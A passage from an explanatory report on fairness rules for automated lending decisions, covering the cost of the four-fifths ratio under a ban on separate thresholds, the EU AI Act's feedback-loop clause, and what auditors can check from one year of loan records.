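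A ban on separate thresholds makes equal rates much more expensive. Take the one-round example with 100 people in group A and 900 in group B, and suppose that the bank had to meet the four-fifths ratio:

| Rule | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Change in A's mean score | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 20% | 70% | +10.5 | 325 |
| Four-fifths ratio, separate thresholds | 56% | 70% | +7.8 | 295 |
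| Four-fifths ratio, same rule for everyone | 76% | 95% | −8.9 | 37 |

If the bank must apply one rule to everyone, its cheapest way to comply is to accept all applicants with a repayment probability of 0.9 or 0.7 and, by lottery, about half of those with 0.3. The bank loses most of its profit, and the extra loans to applicants who are unlikely to repay lower A's mean score. In this example, combining an outcome test with a ban on separate thresholds harms the group the test is meant to protect.

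The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a related argument in its lawsuit to block a New Jersey rule on disparate impact. It claims the rule forces lenders into race-conscious choices that federal law prohibits (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

A fairness penalty might let a lender avoid separate thresholds for each group. The lender could use applicants' groups to calculate the penalty during training but not as an input to the finished policy, so that two applicants with the same record would always have the same chance of approval. The lender would still have chosen the policy for its effect on the groups, and it is unclear whether a court would accept this.

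### Feedback loops in European law

The US tests compare decisions that a lender or employer has already made. They do not measure how those decisions change later applicants. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing this. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go into use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or decide on admission to education.

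An amendment postponed the start of these duties for systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 15 sets no limit on the group gap and does not specify how to measure it. Its clause on feedback loops applies only to systems that keep learning while in use. The clause would not cover Rateike and colleagues' policy, which stays fixed once it is in use, even though that policy is designed to change the population. It would cover an agent that updates itself every month, even if the agent's decisions had little effect on applicants.

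### What an auditor can check from one round

Suppose an auditor receives one year of a lender's records, with each applicant's group, the decision and, for borrowers, whether they repaid:

| Approach | What the auditor needs | Is one year enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Per-round constraint, demographic parity | Groups and decisions | Yes, with enough applicants |
| Per-round constraint, equal opportunity | Also whether refused applicants would have repaid | No |
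| Fairness penalty | The reward formula, the weight λ and the training method | No |
| Long-run constraint | Decisions from every year of the period | Only if one year's gap exceeds the limit for the whole period |
| Fair final state | How decisions change applicants | No |

A long-run constraint might limit the average gap to 5 points over ten years. The yearly gaps could then total up to 50 points. A lender could comply despite a 20-point gap in one year, but a 60-point gap in one year would break the limit regardless of the gaps in the other nine.

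When a lender uses a fairness penalty, an auditor can learn little about its weight, λ, from the lender's records. In the earlier example with policies P and F, the lender chose P, which has a 20-point gap, at every λ below 20. An auditor who sees that gap cannot tell whether the lender gave fairness a substantial weight or none. The auditor could confirm the weight by inspecting the code, but that would only verify what the lender was trying to do.

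Checking equal opportunity requires evidence about refused applicants, and the South African experiment shows how much a lender could provide. About 1,073 of the 1,405 people the lender approved in the usual way repaid in full. From those records alone, an auditor could conclude only that it had approved between 42 and 100 per cent of its good borrowers, because any number of the 1,492 refused applicants might have repaid. Of the marginal applicants who got loans through the experiment, 71.5 per cent repaid. If the other marginal applicants would have repaid at the same rate, the range narrows to between 46 and 66 per cent. That assumption is probably optimistic, because staff chose which of the selected applicants to approve. The range remains wide because the experiment provides no information about the 705 clear refusals. An auditor would need such a range for each group.
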